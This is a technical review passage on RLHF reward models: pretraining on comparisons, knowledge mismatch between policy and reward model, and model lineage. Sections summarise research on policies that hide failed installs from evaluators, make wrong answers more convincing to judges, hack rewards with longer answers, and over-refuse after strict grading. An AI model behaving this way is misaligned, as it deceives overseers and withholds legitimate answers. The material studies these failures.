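A developer can clean up existing comparisons and train on them once, instead of generating new ones for a separate stage. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the largest example, kept 26 million of the 40 million public comparisons it had gathered.

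People checked only a small part of the data. They could search the web, consult language models and have code run, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labeled further comparisons, using similar human-checked ones as examples. The team trained a reward model on the results, used it to help find its weak spots, and collected more data there. After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of comparisons without human help.

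Human work made most of the difference in the team's tests of a single round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-checked examples to the language models' instructions raised the score 0.9 points above plain model filtering. The gain also depended on how people worked. In another test, the score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure with outside tools.

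In an early version of the project, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. With careful curation, a developer may therefore not need tens of millions of comparisons to benefit from this approach.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) handles comparisons of uneven quality by weighting them differently in training rather than discarding some. It tests this on reward models because preference data is noisy and comes from many sources.

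Both approaches depend on the pretraining comparisons resembling the ones the reward model will later make. CodePMP's rule can produce any number of programs, but it can't produce judgments about which apology is more tactful. Curation can supply those judgments only if someone has already collected them.

### Are the comparisons responsible, or the extra data?

CodePMP had a control model trained on the same text without the comparisons, which WorldPM lacked. Yu and colleagues pretrained one model with only the ranking loss, one with only the next-token loss on the better programs, and one with both. The table shows how often each model then picked a correct answer from 256 attempts at a grade-school problem (GSM8K) or a competition problem (MATH).

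| Pretraining loss | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 82.7 | 36.2 |
| Next-token only | 82.3 | 37.2 |
| Both | 84.8 | 41.0 |

At every number of attempts tested, training with both losses beat the next-token loss alone, by 4 to 8 points on MATH and 1 to 3 on GSM8K. This is the best evidence that comparisons add something that next-token training on the same programs doesn't. But the ranking loss alone did no better overall than the next-token loss alone, so next-token training seems to matter as well. WorldPM was trained with only a ranking loss, so it may have missed part of the benefit.

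The evidence from the other projects is less direct. POLAR's controls hold the human rankings constant, but the models without pretraining weren't trained on the additional trillions of tokens. GRAM's two stages used the same collection, so its 4.4-point gain probably doesn't come from a new source of prompts. It could come from the extra training rather than from learning to write answers in pairs. Training on the same answers one at a time would help separate these explanations.

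The kind of comparison matters too. In the CodePMP experiments, pairs made from GitHub code prepared a reward model for math better than pairs from Stack Exchange and Reddit did, and the gap grew as the reward model chose among more answers. Pairs of two model-written programs also worked better than pairs that used the original human code as the better program. These differences suggest that PMP is more than a way of training on extra text, although code may simply be more useful training text for a model that will judge math.

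No study has fine-tuned two models, one with PMP and one without, on the same millions of curated comparisons. That experiment would help a developer choose between PMP and curation. WorldPM came closest, and its average gain for the largest model had shrunk to 0.3 points by 800,000 comparisons. That trend suggests PMP would add little accuracy to a reward model trained on Skywork's 26 million. PMP might still be worthwhile if the benefit appears in the policy instead, as with POLAR.

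## What goes wrong when the policy knows more than its reward model?

A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones scores both alike, so it can teach a policy to guess confidently instead of expressing uncertainty. Meta initialized Llama 2's reward models from chat checkpoints to prevent this. Later experiments confirm the problem but suggest that a shared starting checkpoint is not enough to solve it.

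A knowledge mismatch occurs when the policy knows facts the reward model does not, or the reverse. Its effects depend on which model knows the fact. The table also includes two related cases in which neither model knows it.

| Who knows the fact | What the reward model tends to do | What the policy may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Only the policy | Scores true and false claims alike, or doubts a true one | To guess, or to withhold what it knows |
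| Only the reward model | Penalizes wrong guesses | To abstain, or to repeat lucky guesses |
| Only the labelers | Explains their choices by length, tone or other surface cues | To imitate those cues |
| Neither model, and both believe the same falsehood | Rewards the false claim | To keep making it |

### Meta's argument and Schulman's

Meta worried that an "information mismatch" between the chat model and its reward model could lead the reward model to favor hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The relevant knowledge comes from pretraining, so the argument supports initializing the reward model from any checkpoint descended from the same pretrained model, but gives no reason to prefer a chat checkpoint to a base one.

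Another part of Meta's training could still have created a mismatch. Meta sampled answers only from its 70-billion-parameter chat model, kept the ones its reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the smaller chat models on them. This trained the smaller models to reproduce facts that perhaps only the largest one had learned.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in a 2023 talk why such training is harmful. In an example reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, the fine-tuning data pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off movie with the answer "Solo". This trains a model to recall facts if it learned the title in pretraining, but to make up answers if it didn't. The people who write the examples can't avoid this because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

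Goldberg (2023) made this argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Made-up answers are usually wrong and earn low scores, so the model learns to rely on what it knows or to abstain. Goldberg suggested a high reward for a correct answer, a much lower one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. But training can reinforce abstaining only if the model already says "I don't know" sometimes.

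All this assumes that the reward can detect made-up answers. Schulman acknowledged in the talk that OpenAI's reward model, trained on rankings, could not indicate how much better one answer was than another. He added that labelers often lacked the information to verify a claim, so their ratings reflected "what's convincing, what sounds right". The abstract of another talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023), describes the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the goal and the result.

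A commenter on Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT's SFT models made up facts less often than the models that also went through reinforcement learning. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. The result shows that adding reinforcement learning from human comparisons doesn't automatically reduce hallucination, but it doesn't refute Schulman's argument about SFT.

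### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a correct answer is worth +1, a wrong answer −2 and "I don't know" 0. If a policy has probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of answering is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-2) = 3p - 2$$

The policy should therefore answer only when it is more than two-thirds sure. At 20% confidence, a guess earns −1.4 on average. A reward model that can check the fact will score answers this way, and the policy will learn to abstain when it is unsure.

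Now suppose the reward model can't check the fact. In its training data, confident answers were right 80% of the time, so its best estimate for any confident answer is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 0.4$. It gives +0.4 whether the policy assigns its answer a 95% or a 20% chance of being right, and 0 for "I don't know", so the policy gets the most reward by always guessing. Once it does, its confident answers are no longer right 80% of the time, but the reward model is fixed and still gives them +0.4.

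Even partial knowledge would help. If the reward model can check a fraction $k$ of the facts, and the policy can't tell which ones, a guess made with 20% confidence earns

$$-1.4k + 0.4(1-k) = 0.4 - 1.8k$$

This is negative once the reward model can check more than 22% of the facts. For a guess made with 50% confidence, the threshold rises to 44%. A reward model that can check only some facts therefore discourages the least confident guesses first. But if it can check history and not chemistry, the policy can learn to abstain on history questions and guess on chemistry questions.

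Training on comparisons adds the problem Schulman raised about rankings. Suppose labelers check the facts, prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Confident answers that are right 80% of the time then win 80% of these comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model that can't check facts will score them $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, above "I don't know". The gap would be the same if a wrong answer were worth −20 instead of −2, because a comparison records only which answer won. Such a model favors confident answers whenever they are right more than half the time, although in this example it should favor them only when they are right more than two-thirds of the time.

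### When labelers look facts up

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran an experiment much like this example. They trained Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning on trivia questions, with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also received −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it received 0, the model increasingly abstained on them. With an accurate reward, a policy can therefore learn to act on its own uncertainty.

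The team then trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were true, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar test answers, including false ones. If they were all false, it gave low scores. When a reward model can't check a claim, it seems to fall back on the typical label for unfamiliar claims in its training data, much as the reward model in the worked example falls back on 0.4.

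Accurate labels can be misleading when the reward model lacks knowledge the policy has. Suppose labelers look up the birth year of an obscure composer and mark the answer with the right year as better. The reward model can't learn from that label how to check other composers' birth years. If the better answers also tend to be longer or more precise, it can fit the labelers' choices by rewarding length or precision.

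Kang and colleagues tested a version of this problem on biographies and plot summaries. They trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5 and another on answers from Llama 2 7B. They labeled both sets with FActScore, an automatic checker that looks up each claim, giving +2 for every true fact and −3 for every false one. They then trained a policy with each reward model.

| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
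|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The team's explanation is that GPT-3.5's answers contained true facts that Llama 2 couldn't verify, and that the high labels on those answers taught the reward model to score unfamiliar claims highly. When Llama 2 wrote the training answers instead, its unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so the reward model learned to give such claims lower scores. The two policies produced about the same number of true facts, but the one whose reward model was trained on Llama 2's answers produced far fewer false ones.

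This is the best evidence on Meta's argument, and it is mostly unfavorable. The policy and both reward models started from Llama 2 7B, yet the reward model trained on answers from a model with different knowledge still greatly overrated unfamiliar claims. But the better reward model had also trained on answers more like the policy's, which could have made it more accurate for reasons unrelated to factual knowledge.

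Letting labelers look things up improved the benchmark scores of Skywork's reward models, so labelers shouldn't necessarily stop doing it. But a reward model can do well on average while overrating the claims it can't check.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

The clearest mathematical treatment of a related problem concerns people instead of reward models. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what an AI agent did. Let $s$ be the full sequence of events, $G(s)$ its true value and $O(s)$ the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator has a belief $B$ about which sequences could have produced that view, and judges by the expected value. Standard RLHF then learns

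$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

In the paper's example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log is clean and the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, an agent that hides a failed installation gets a higher reward than one that reports it.

Lang and colleagues proved that when RLHF leads to a worse policy in this setting, the policy must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy earns a higher reward by making the evaluator overestimate it more. In overjustification, it gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

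The worked example fits the same formula, with the reward model as an evaluator that can detect an answer's confident tone but not whether the answer is true. The formula gives +0.4 for every confident answer. A wrong answer is worth −2, so the reward model overestimates it by 2.4. A policy that guesses when it is 20% confident gets more reward than one that abstains, and it also causes more overestimation. This matches the definition of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require any intent to deceive.

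The two problems need different remedies. In the setting that Lang and colleagues studied, the human evaluators lack information, so the failure remains even with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly. In a knowledge mismatch, the evaluators' choices may be right, but the reward model may lack the knowledge to represent the reasons for them. A more knowledgeable reward model could fix only the mismatch, because it could not recover information that the evaluators never had.

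If a developer knows what evaluators believe about what they can't see, RLHF can partly correct for those beliefs. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this correction led to the best policy in three. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices were consistent with more than one goal, so even a perfect model of the evaluator wasn't enough to determine the right one.

### When the reward model knows more

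A reward model that has more knowledge than its policy is usually less of a problem. It can't easily teach the policy the missing facts, but it can penalize wrong guesses, as long as abstaining gets a higher reward than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a reward that only separates correct answers from all others with one that treats "I don't know" as a third category. On average across four sets of questions, the model trained with the first reward gave false answers 47.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the second. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with three categories abstained 84.5% of the time.

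The opposite risk is that the policy becomes too cautious. *KARL* (2026) argues that fixed rewards, which don't account for what the policy knows, quickly push it toward abstaining, so it suppresses correct answers along with false ones. *KARL* instead estimates what the policy currently knows during training and adjusts the reward to match.

A knowledgeable reward model can also cause the problem in Schulman's "Solo" example if developers use it to choose answers for the policy to imitate. If each sampled answer has a 20% chance of being right, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent samples is right. The reward model picks out the right answer, and fine-tuning on it teaches the policy to state a guess with confidence. Reinforcement learning is less likely to teach this because it also penalizes the wrong guesses.

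### How much of a grader's knowledge reaches the policy?

Both 2023 arguments depend on the assumption that the reward model's knowledge greatly affects the policy. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this assumption in 814 reinforcement learning runs. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". The graders included the answer key and several language models, each about the size of the policy, that judged answers without seeing the correct one.

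A lenient grader did cause the expected harm. A Qwen judge at its default setting accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Policies trained with this judge never learned to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions when trained on the judge's rewards, compared with 11 when the answer key assigned the rewards.

The policy mostly learned when to trust its own knowledge, but knowledge of particular facts hardly transferred to new questions. When a judge rewarded a false answer, the policy memorized it for that question, with little effect on others. Training with graders that knew the correct answers fixed only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training with a grader that had no outside knowledge. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only reinforce answers the policy already gives, and that the grader is absent when the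 policy answers a new question.

They therefore tried a reward based only on the policy's own knowledge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, that answer counted as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six combinations of model and question set, this reward trailed the answer key by an average of only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale.

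This comes close to Meta's ideal of a reward that has the same knowledge as the policy, and it mostly worked. But adding knowledge improved the results further. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge added 2.0 points on average, and showing the Qwen judge the correct answers added 3.1. The self-based reward also scored 3.4 points below the answer key in one combination, where Qwen was so overconfident that at least 29 of its 32 answers had to agree before the shared answer was right half the time.

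### A grader's doubts can hide what the policy knows

Judges can also be too strict. To teach abstention, Yue and Vance raised the Qwen judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. The judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it could name before training, none of which had appeared in training.

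The policy could still answer most of the questions it had refused. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but this fell short of its threshold, which was above 98%.

A further experiment confirmed that those few verdicts were responsible. The researchers used a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only its verdicts on the 12 capitals. Llama refused to answer for 5% of the unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Developers would not have noticed this loss from overall accuracy or the overall abstention rate.

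These results may not apply fully to RLHF. The judges estimated whether short answers were correct, while a reward model trained on comparisons also scores style, tone and usefulness. Yue and Vance didn't establish whether the same kind of doubt spreads in open-ended writing. They also limited how far the policies could move from their starting point.

### Would sharing a checkpoint help?

None of these experiments compared a reward model that shares the policy's starting checkpoint with one that doesn't. Lineage did affect reinforcement learning in Malik and colleagues' experiments, but that doesn't show that shared knowledge was the reason. Meta's claim is therefore plausible but untested, and there are several objections to it.

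A reward model and a policy that start from the same checkpoint also share its factual errors. If pretraining taught both models the wrong inventor for a device, the reward model will approve when the policy names that person. A reward model from another family might catch the mistake, but models from different families often make the same errors. Yue and Vance compared judges from four developers and found that when one wrongly rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges still made the policies refuse most of the former capitals. Choosing a reward model from another family therefore gives less protection than it seems to, so starting from a shared checkpoint is a smaller disadvantage.

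A reward model may also have knowledge that it doesn't use in its score. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used the same Qwen3 4B model as both policy and judge, so both started with the same knowledge. The policy answered grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The policy had learned to make wrong answers more convincing, and judges from other model families also accepted many of them.

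The judge could solve most of these problems itself. It still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when Zhou asked it to recompute the solution before giving a verdict, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A scalar reward model can't write out an answer before scoring, so it may be especially prone to this failure, although Zhou tested only judges that generate text. *Features as Rewards* (2026) tries to use stored knowledge more directly. It estimates the model's confidence in a claim from the model's internal signals, and rewards the policy for claims with high confidence. This works only if that confidence is well calibrated.

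Matching the reward model's knowledge to the policy's may also be the wrong goal. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen policies on math problems with judges of varying ability. In the main comparison, the policy facing the judge with the larger advantage over it fooled that judge 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the advantage were decisive. How thoroughly a policy fooled its judge depended more on the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones than on its advantage over the policy. With only 12 combinations of policy and judge, Wang couldn't statistically rule out the advantage as the cause. But the results suggest that a reward model's own ability to recognize errors may matter more than whether its knowledge matches the policy's.

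Finally, a policy that can search the web can get information its reward model lacks, even if the two have the same weights. The policy might find a page about yesterday's election and report the result correctly, while the reward model has only an unfamiliar claim to judge. Giving the reward model the same page would close this gap, whatever checkpoint it started from.

Long reasoning creates a similar gap, because the policy can work out an answer that a reward model initialized from the same pretrained model can't quickly check. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports more hallucination in models trained to reason at length, and suggests that rewards based only on the final answer may be the cause. *KnowRL* (2025) instead splits the reasoning into individual claims and checks each one against an outside knowledge base. This makes the reward depend less on what either model learned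 in pretraining, but the method can only check facts that the knowledge base contains.

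## Must the reward model and the policy descend from the same model?

The reward model and the policy don't need a common ancestor, since reward models from one family have improved policies from another in several projects. The main evidence for matching them comes from RewardBench 2. Reward models built on Llama Instruct scored highest on the benchmark but were poor at training a Tülu policy, even though Tülu and Llama Instruct both come from Llama 3.1 8B.

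### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B with each of 17 reward models. They took the prompts from the Tülu comparisons. For each reward model, they reported the policy checkpoint with the highest average score on nine tests.

The policy started at 54.1. Tülu's DPO checkpoint, which trained on the same comparisons without a reward model, scored 60.3.

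| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Training comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (nine models) | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tülu SFT (two models) | Skywork only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct (three models) | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
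| Tülu SFT (three deliberately bad models) | Tülu, with reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row all brought the policy to about the level of the DPO checkpoint, although their benchmark scores spanned 19 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Above a fairly low threshold, a more accurate reward model didn't produce a better policy.

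With the Llama Instruct reward models, the policy improved by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the first group. One of the deliberately bad reward models did as well as the best of them.

Some of the runs can be compared more closely because they used the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. With the Tülu data alone, policies scored 59.5 and 60.3 when trained with two reward models from Tülu SFT, and 56.4 with one from Llama Instruct. With both sets of data, they scored 60.4 with the reward model from Tülu SFT, and 54.5 and 55.8 with two from Llama Instruct. Policies therefore scored 3 to 6 points lower when the reward model started from Llama Instruct. Repeated runs with the same listed settings differed by about 1 point, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap also remained when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weaker.

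The reward model doesn't have to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. Two of the nine reward models in the first row started from the final Tülu checkpoint, which had already been trained with DPO and reinforcement learning, and the policy scored 59.8 and 59.9 with them.

The result still rests on three reward models and a single policy. The team tested only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, because handling two tokenizers is complicated. The experiment therefore compares two branches of one model family and can't show what happens with a reward model from Qwen or Gemma.

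### Why did best-of-N give the opposite result?

In the best-of-N tests, which used the same Tülu SFT policy, the three Llama Instruct reward models did best of the 17. They were evidently good at ranking Tülu's answers, at least those generated before PPO. This fits the correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-N results mentioned earlier.

Best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking, so it picks the same answer whether the top score leads by 0.01 points or 10. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N but can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning, where the size of the score differences affects each update. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those it ranked well at the start.

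The gap between best-of-N and reinforcement learning results can appear even when the reward model and the policy share a lineage. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), both started from Llama 3.2 Instruct models. Three ways of training the reward model gave similar best-of-N results, but with two of them the policy soon got worse under PPO because of reward hacking. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with successive checkpoints of a single judge and found that the most accurate checkpoint need not be the best one to train with. A high benchmark score followed by poor reinforcement learning results is therefore not, by itself, evidence of mismatched lineage. Malik and colleagues' comparison of reward models that differ only in their starting checkpoint is stronger evidence on whether lineage matters.

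### What could explain the gap?

Tülu and Llama Instruct share a base model, so different pretraining can't explain the result. The knowledge mismatch that worried Meta is also an unlikely cause for the same reason.

Prompts matter, but they can't explain this gap either, because all three Llama Instruct reward models had trained on the Tülu comparisons and so had seen the same prompts and answers as the successful models. Malik and colleagues found a separate, smaller loss when reward models from Tülu SFT had trained only on Skywork's comparisons, which they attributed to the difference between those prompts and the ones used in PPO. The answers may have contributed too, since the Tülu comparisons include answers written by Tülu SFT and Skywork's come from other collections.

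That leaves the two developers' post-training, which taught the models different styles of answering and probably changed how they represent answers internally. Reward models slightly prefer their own family's answers, but this preference seems too weak to explain a loss of several points, especially since it did no visible harm in best-of-N. Differences in the scores themselves are a more promising explanation.

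One such difference is the scale of the scores. The formula given earlier for the best possible policy depends on the scores only through their ratio to $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore change a policy by very different amounts. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama Instruct runs with $\beta$ at 0.0325 instead of 0.05, which is equivalent to multiplying the scores by about 1.5. If the two groups' scores differed in scale by more than that, and the training code didn't correct for it, the problem could remain.

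Rescaling can't fix every difference in spread. Razin and colleagues studied reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model places the policy's answers to the same prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose a reward model gives about 3 to every answer to an easy prompt and about −3 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores vary widely overall, but they differ too little within each prompt to give the policy much information about which answer to prefer. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve the policy grows at least in proportion to the average within-prompt variance raised to the power −1/3. If that variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time becomes ten times as long, however accurate the rankings are.

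Reward variance also depends on the policy. If a reward model gives +1 to answers in one style and −1 to all others, the variance is 1 for a policy that writes in that style half the time, but about 0.004 for a policy that does so once in 1,000 answers. The second policy gets very little signal to learn from. A reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another, even if the two write equally good answers on average.

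To test the theory, the team trained five reward models from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They varied the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own answers. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment.

| Share of comparisons from the policy | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.314 | 0.555 | 0.630 |
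| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 58.7% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | 76.2% | 75.8% | 63.0% |

All five started from the same checkpoint, yet variance doubled. A reward model can therefore fit its policy badly even when both descend from the same model, and training the reward model on the policy's own answers can improve the fit. In another run, the policy was first fine-tuned on preferred answers from the reward model's training data. Variance was then about 0.75 whether or not the comparisons used the policy's answers, perhaps because the two kinds of answer were already similar.

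The team also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking ArmoRM's scores on half the prompts by a factor of 1,000. Policies trained with it improved more slowly than those trained with less accurate reward models. Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's improvement after the first stage of training. With a smaller Pythia policy, that correlation fell to 0.41, but an average of variance and accuracy still correlated at 0.89 with improvement. Six models are too few for precise estimates, and the artificial one strongly affects the result.

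Low variance could explain the Llama Instruct result if those reward models gave Tülu's answers nearly equal scores. The main alternative is reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained one policy with several reward models, reports that vulnerability to hacking played a decisive role. With one of them, the policy raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers. Final test scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but the training curves should differ. With low variance, the reward should rise slowly, whereas with hacking it should rise quickly while the test results stall or fall.

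PPO's value function is another possible cause. If Malik and colleagues initialized it from the reward model, as both OpenAI teams did, a mismatched reward model would also have produced a mismatched value function. Repeating the experiment with GRPO, which has no value function, would show how much the value function contributes.

A developer can check for some of these problems before a long training run. Razin and colleagues measured variance and accuracy on 500 prompts, using ten of the policy's answers to each. This takes far less compute than reinforcement learning, although measuring accuracy requires a person or another model to judge the answers.

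### Do reward models from other families work?

The broadest evidence comes from the PPO runs in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. The table shows by how many points each of the five conventional reward models changed the four policies' average scores over 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
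| InternLM2, 20B | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork, from Gemma 2 27B | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| WorldPM, from Qwen2.5 72B | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |

In 15 of the 20 pairings, the reward model and the policy came from different families. The policy improved in 13 of these, stayed level in one and got slightly worse in one. One reward model started from the same checkpoint as the Llama policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the policy improved slightly more with the larger reward model from Gemma.

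The table contains some evidence of a family effect. The two InternLM2 reward models did about as well as the smaller Skywork model on the InternLM3 policy, but trailed it by 0.8 to 2.1 points on the other three policies. The smaller Skywork model also came closest to the larger one on the Llama policy. But WorldPM shows no such pattern, since its largest gain was on InternLM3 rather than on either Qwen policy. If a family advantage exists here, it is much smaller than the differences between reward models. These policies had already had full post-training, so they may have had less to gain from a good match than Tülu SFT did.

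In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used one Llama-based reward model from Skywork to train two policies with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.5% to 21.9% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 22.9% to 28.4% for Llama 3 8B. The Qwen policy therefore gained at least as much, despite coming from a different family than the reward model. Its answers also became 43% longer, compared with 15% for the Llama policy, so it may have exploited the reward model more, though the difference in model size could equally explain this.

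Developers also train policies with reward models from other model families. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Nano with a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen3. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) deliberately combines a Qwen policy, a Gemma evaluator and a Gemini judge to reduce self-preference and circular evaluation. These projects show that a reward model from a different family can work, but not whether one from the policy's own family would have worked better.

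Razin and colleagues tested several policies with the same four public reward models, two based on Llama and two on Gemma. The best reward model varied from policy to policy, as their theory predicted, and the most accurate one was not always the best. One Gemma-based model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores. But because it was inaccurate, the policies improved less when scored by ArmoRM, despite the high variance.

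The closest 2026 follow-up is *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues in the same group. They trained two Llama policies, one OLMo policy and one Qwen policy, each with 13 reward models. They chose the reward models to cover a range of benchmark scores, not to test lineage. Ranking accuracy again poorly predicted how much a policy improved.

Their theory gives another reason why an accurate reward model may train a policy badly. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. The policy was more likely to write the mediocre answer at first, so training reinforced that answer and then stalled. When the team wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 too, the policy moved directly to the best one.

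Shang and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of accuracy that takes the policy into account. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse answer scores below the policy's current average, because training generally won't reinforce those answers. The new measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers still have no score that can reliably replace a trial run with their own policy.

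Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the released model. A developer would use the same comparisons and settings but start from a checkpoint in the policy's own lineage. This is sensible advice for developers with the resources to train a reward model. For those without them, the results from other families suggest that a strong public reward model is still worth trying.

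### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

Huang and colleagues tried to keep the reward model matched to the policy throughout training. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as the text of its answers. They had found that answers with similar hidden states in the policy's deeper layers tended to receive similar rewards, which suggested that these states contain useful information about quality.

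R2M adds an attention layer that combines the reward model's hidden state at the end of the answer with information from the policy's last-layer states for the whole prompt and answer. The layer can connect models of different widths, so the reward model and the policy needn't come from the same family. At the start of training, the score depends entirely on the reward model's hidden state, and the weight of the policy's information then grows gradually.

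After each policy update, R2M also updates the new layer and the scoring head, while the rest of the reward model stays fixed. This needs no new human labels because, for each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one and trains on that pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term discourages near-ties among the scores in each group so that one answer stands out.

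The table compares length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for policies trained with RLOO.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| Fixed | 21.9 | 28.4 |
| Only the scoring head updated | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 |
| R2M without updates | 15.8 | 24.4 |

Updating the scoring head accounts for a little under half of R2M's gain over the fixed reward model, and the policy's hidden states seem to account for the rest. But the reward model has to learn how to use them. Without updates, adding the hidden states made the results much worse, and random noise in their place was similarly harmful.

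Training the reward model on its own rankings could also reinforce its mistakes. If it already favors long answers, the longest answer will often become the "better" one in the next pair. In these experiments, however, its accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, the source of the training prompts, rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy.

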